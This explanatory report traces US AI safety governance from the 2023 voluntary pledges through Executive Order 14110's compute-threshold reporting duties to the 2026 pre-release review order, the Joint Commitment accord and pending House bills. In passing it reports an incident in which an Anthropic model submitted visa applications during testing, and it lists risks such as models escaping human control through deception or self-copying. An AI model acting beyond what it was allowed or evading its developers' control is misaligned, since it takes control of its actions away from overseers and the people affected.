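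Many of the practices predated the pledges. Google told the Brennan Center that its commitments built on work it had begun in 2014, and Palantir's bug bounty dates from 2019. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute told FedScoop that the pledges were broad and not "game-changing". Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies would probably keep investing in most of these areas even if the pledges disappeared. Buchanan, who had reason to credit the pledges, said companies looked for misuse of their systems "in part because of their commitments" and in part because it was good for business.

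The scores do not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 44.6%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the pledges better. Their automated search also covered actions since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn a point for something it did before it signed.

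A better test would compare the change in each company's practices after it signed with the change at a developer that never publicly joined, such as Elon Musk's xAI. None of these assessments did so. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did for each promise, partly to show what they would not have done otherwise.

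## From pledges to reporting duties, and back to pledges

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 required some AI developers to report to the federal government on subjects the July commitments had covered, including red-teaming and the protection of model weights. These duties lasted until Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. In 2026 the Trump administration set up two voluntary arrangements, one giving officials early access to new models and one bringing in outside auditors.

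### What companies had to report

The legal basis for the reporting duty was the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and demand information from it for national defense. Biden gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one.

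The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

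Companies had to report on three subjects, on an ongoing basis:

- current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and the physical and digital security around them
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives

Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. Under a different statute, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

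The commerce secretary was to decide which models and clusters were large enough to be covered. Until then, interim thresholds applied. A model was covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster was covered if it was in a single data center with very fast internal networking and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second.

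Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips, each performing 4×10¹⁴ operations a second. Together the chips perform 8×10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 6.9×10²³ a day. After 100 days the total is about 6.9×10²⁵, which is below the general threshold. The run crosses that threshold on day 145. A model trained mainly on biological sequences would cross its lower threshold in about three and a half hours. The cluster itself would probably not be reportable. If each chip had a theoretical maximum of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster would reach a fifth of the limit.

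A company planning a 150-day run on these chips probably had to report before day 145, because the duty covered planned training. The wording leaves some doubt, since the interim threshold refers to a model that "was trained" with that much computing power. A run planned to stop at day 140 would have stayed below the threshold, however capable the model.

The fixed number avoided the ambiguity in the scope of the 2023 commitments. The order also applied to companies that had never publicly joined them, such as xAI.

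### Which pledges became duties

The order treated the eight pledges very differently:

| 2023 pledge | Under Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Duty to report results; federal guidance on how to test |
| Information sharing | Duty to report to the government; sharing between companies stayed voluntary |
| Protection of model weights | Duty to report protections; no required level of security |
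| Rewards for reports of flaws | No reporting duty |
| Labelling AI-made content | Federal study of labelling methods; no reporting duty |
| Transparency reports | Some of the same information went to the government; publication stayed voluntary |
| Research on societal risks | No reporting duty |
| Society's challenges | No reporting duty |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and to adapt its existing advice on risk management and secure software to generative AI. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on the available tools for marking and detecting AI-made content.

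The red-teaming duty closely followed the pledge. Before NIST produced its guidance, companies had to report results in four areas that the pledge also covered: biological weapons, hacking, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-copying. But the duty left out the chemical and radiological weapons named in the pledge, as well as the pledge's fifth area, societal harms such as discrimination. Biden devoted a principle to civil rights elsewhere in the order, so the omission of societal harms probably reflects the DPA's focus on national defense.

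For model weights, the change from a pledge to a reporting duty mostly affected who would know how well companies protected them. A company with poor security could comply by describing it accurately. But because the report to the government would have been confidential, companies would have lost their best excuse for not disclosing their security.

### Disclosure of tests, not a duty to test

Until NIST issued guidance, the order required a company to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" in the four areas. A company that had done no testing could comply by reporting that. The text therefore does not support Ben Buchanan's claim that the order made sure companies were "actually doing the safety tests".

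After NIST issued guidance, companies would have had to report how their models performed in "relevant AI red-team testing" based on it. This wording implies that companies would test, but the White House text does not require a particular test or set a passing score. Section 4.2 also does not give officials the power to delay a model that did badly.

Buchanan's claim is more defensible as a description of the likely effect. Few companies would want to tell the Commerce Department that they had built one of the world's largest models and never checked whether it could help make a biological weapon. The DPA also makes it a crime to willfully refuse a lawful demand for information, punishable by up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine. The reporting duty was therefore enforceable, unlike the pledges. But the government would still have been reading the companies' own accounts of their tests.

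### Fifteen months in force

In January 2024, the Commerce Department began using the DPA to collect information. On January 29, the White House announced that developers of the most powerful systems now had to report to the department, including on their safety tests.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly for companies that were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to do so within six months. The department had not finished the rule when Trump repealed the order, and the rule never took effect.

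The threshold was high enough that few models, if any, crossed it before the repeal. Meta put the training of its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, at 3.8×10²⁵ operations, well under half the threshold. The clearest candidate for crossing it is xAI's Grok 3, whose training used several times the threshold by outside estimates. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, about four weeks after the repeal, but must have done much of the training while the order was in force. Companies' reports to the department were confidential, so the public cannot tell what, if anything, xAI disclosed.

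### The Defense Production Act and the claim of missing authority

Critics, many of them Republicans, argued that Biden had stretched the DPA, which Congress passed during the Korean War so that the president could secure supplies for the military. They said it was not meant for supervising a largely commercial technology in peacetime, and that Congress should create any new duties of this kind.

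Defenders could reply that the act covers more than weapons factories. It includes the protection of critical infrastructure, and the Commerce Department had long used its information-gathering powers to survey industries that matter to defense. A model that might find flaws in power plant software is a reasonable subject for such a survey. The reply is weaker on the form of the duty, because a survey usually describes an industry at one time, while the order called for continuing reports on safety. No court settled the dispute before the repeal.

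The order also complicates the administration's explanation that it sought pledges because the executive branch had no authority to impose the duties it wanted. Biden used the DPA to demand red-teaming results in October 2023, and the same law was available in July, so lack of authority cannot explain why the government first relied on the companies' goodwill for that information. Speed is a better explanation, since officials needed time to define the models and draft the order.

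The claim is stronger for duties that would have changed companies' conduct. The order did not require any of the measures that Buchanan later said were beyond the government's power, such as watermarks. It required a company to describe its security but not to improve it. The administration's actions are consistent with a belief that it could demand information but needed Congress for almost everything else.

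### Repeal, and a new order on frontier models

Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, and he repealed it on his first day back in office. Chief of staff Jeff Zients had warned in 2023 that only legislation could make the administration's AI measures last. The DPA did not change, so a later president could try to use it the same way.

In the spring of 2026, the government again became interested in seeing models early. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. In May, large technology companies agreed to share models with the government for national security reviews, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. The article describes these agreements as broader and more structured than the voluntary testing arrangements the Biden administration had made with OpenAI and Anthropic.

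On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process works roughly as follows:

1. Officials build a classified set of tests for AI models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides, in consultation with other officials, which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
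3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses first.

Developers participate voluntarily, and the order rules out using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A May draft that Trump shelved gave the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

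This voluntary arrangement offers stronger verification than Biden's mandatory one in one respect, because officials can test a model themselves instead of receiving a company's report on it, as they did under the 2023 order. However, the 2026 process focuses on hacking, and its threshold is classified, so a company has to ask the government whether its model is "covered". Under the 2023 order, a company could work out for itself whether it would pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

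### How voluntary the review is

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. On June 26 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

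The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events show the framework is voluntary "in name only". It reasons that a company cannot freely refuse a request when it has just watched the government restrict a competitor's models. The center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the administration acted without explicit authority from Congress and with few safeguards against abuse. It also notes that the administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic over defense contracts, which makes retaliation easier to suspect.

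These events show strong government influence over releases, but they don't quite amount to a licensing system. The June export controls used a separate power and applied to one company. OpenAI's delay lasted twelve days, and the company described the government's action as a request. It is unclear what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. But Altman's reaction shows that the company would have preferred to launch more widely, and the export controls gave it a good reason to agree. The 2023 commitments, by contrast, gave the government no say over when a company released a model.

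The administration has kept the review's rules private, so outsiders cannot check how it works. The 2023 commitments were weaker, but they were public. On August 4 officials went over the finished framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The administration has also not disclosed which models are covered, the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A group of organizations asked the administration to release the framework, arguing that Congress needed full access to it to write its own rules (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

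### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on September 29, after a meeting with Trump. All but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the original seven signatories, did not sign the new one.

According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord has four points. The companies promised to set up internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also promised outside evaluation and an independent board committee to review progress. The emphasis on hacking followed a series of security incidents, including a breach of the AI platform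 Hugging Face that led to a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", but the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. When asked about bad actors, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. As Duball points out, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which has the most obvious power over broken corporate promises. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start", much as Biden's White House had called the 2023 commitments a first step.

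The accord had no dates at first. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, added them later. The group's first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). By mid-October the task force had told companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

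On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists from the White House's statement. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still called the accord "nonbinding".

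| | 2023 commitments | Joint Commitment of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Sixteen by July 2024 | Six |
| Outside check on compliance | None | Auditor hired by each company |
| Internal check on compliance | None specified | Safety team and independent board committee |
| Deadlines | None | First steps due in December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Penalty for a broken promise | None | None announced |

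The auditors are an improvement on 2023, when no one was responsible for checking whether companies kept their commitments. How much they add will depend on details that the December announcement left open. A company that hires its own auditor can influence what the auditor examines, and an audit against minimum standards the company set for itself would show only that it met them. The public will also learn little if the findings go only to the board.

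The accord is hardly stronger on enforcement, but its deadlines make some failures easier to spot. Anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas no company could clearly break the 2023 pledge to "prioritize research." The Federal Trade Commission might also find a dated promise easier to use in a deception case, but it would still have to show that the promise mattered to consumers.

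Reactions to the accord differed mainly over whether self-regulation was enough. Londono (2026) welcomed it as a largely positive step toward a self-regulatory standard in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, but noted that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the competitive race between developers.

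### Bills before Congress

Several House bills would turn parts of these promises into law. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on July 23, 2026, with support from both parties. It would require model cards, risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This would make binding both the model cards in the 2023 commitments and the audits in the 2026 accord. The bill also aims to replace differing state rules with a national standard.

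*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers some risks that the 2023 commitments barely addressed, such as a model evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. It excludes risks from information already available in a similar form elsewhere.

Ted Lieu's 2023 bill would only have created a commission to study AI regulation. He is now sponsoring a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for another bipartisan safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

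None of these proposals had become law by early December. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the difficulty of passing legislation to a lack of consensus and to Trump's opposition to regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave another reason, saying that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI. Biden's officials had made a similar argument for taking voluntary pledges in 2023.
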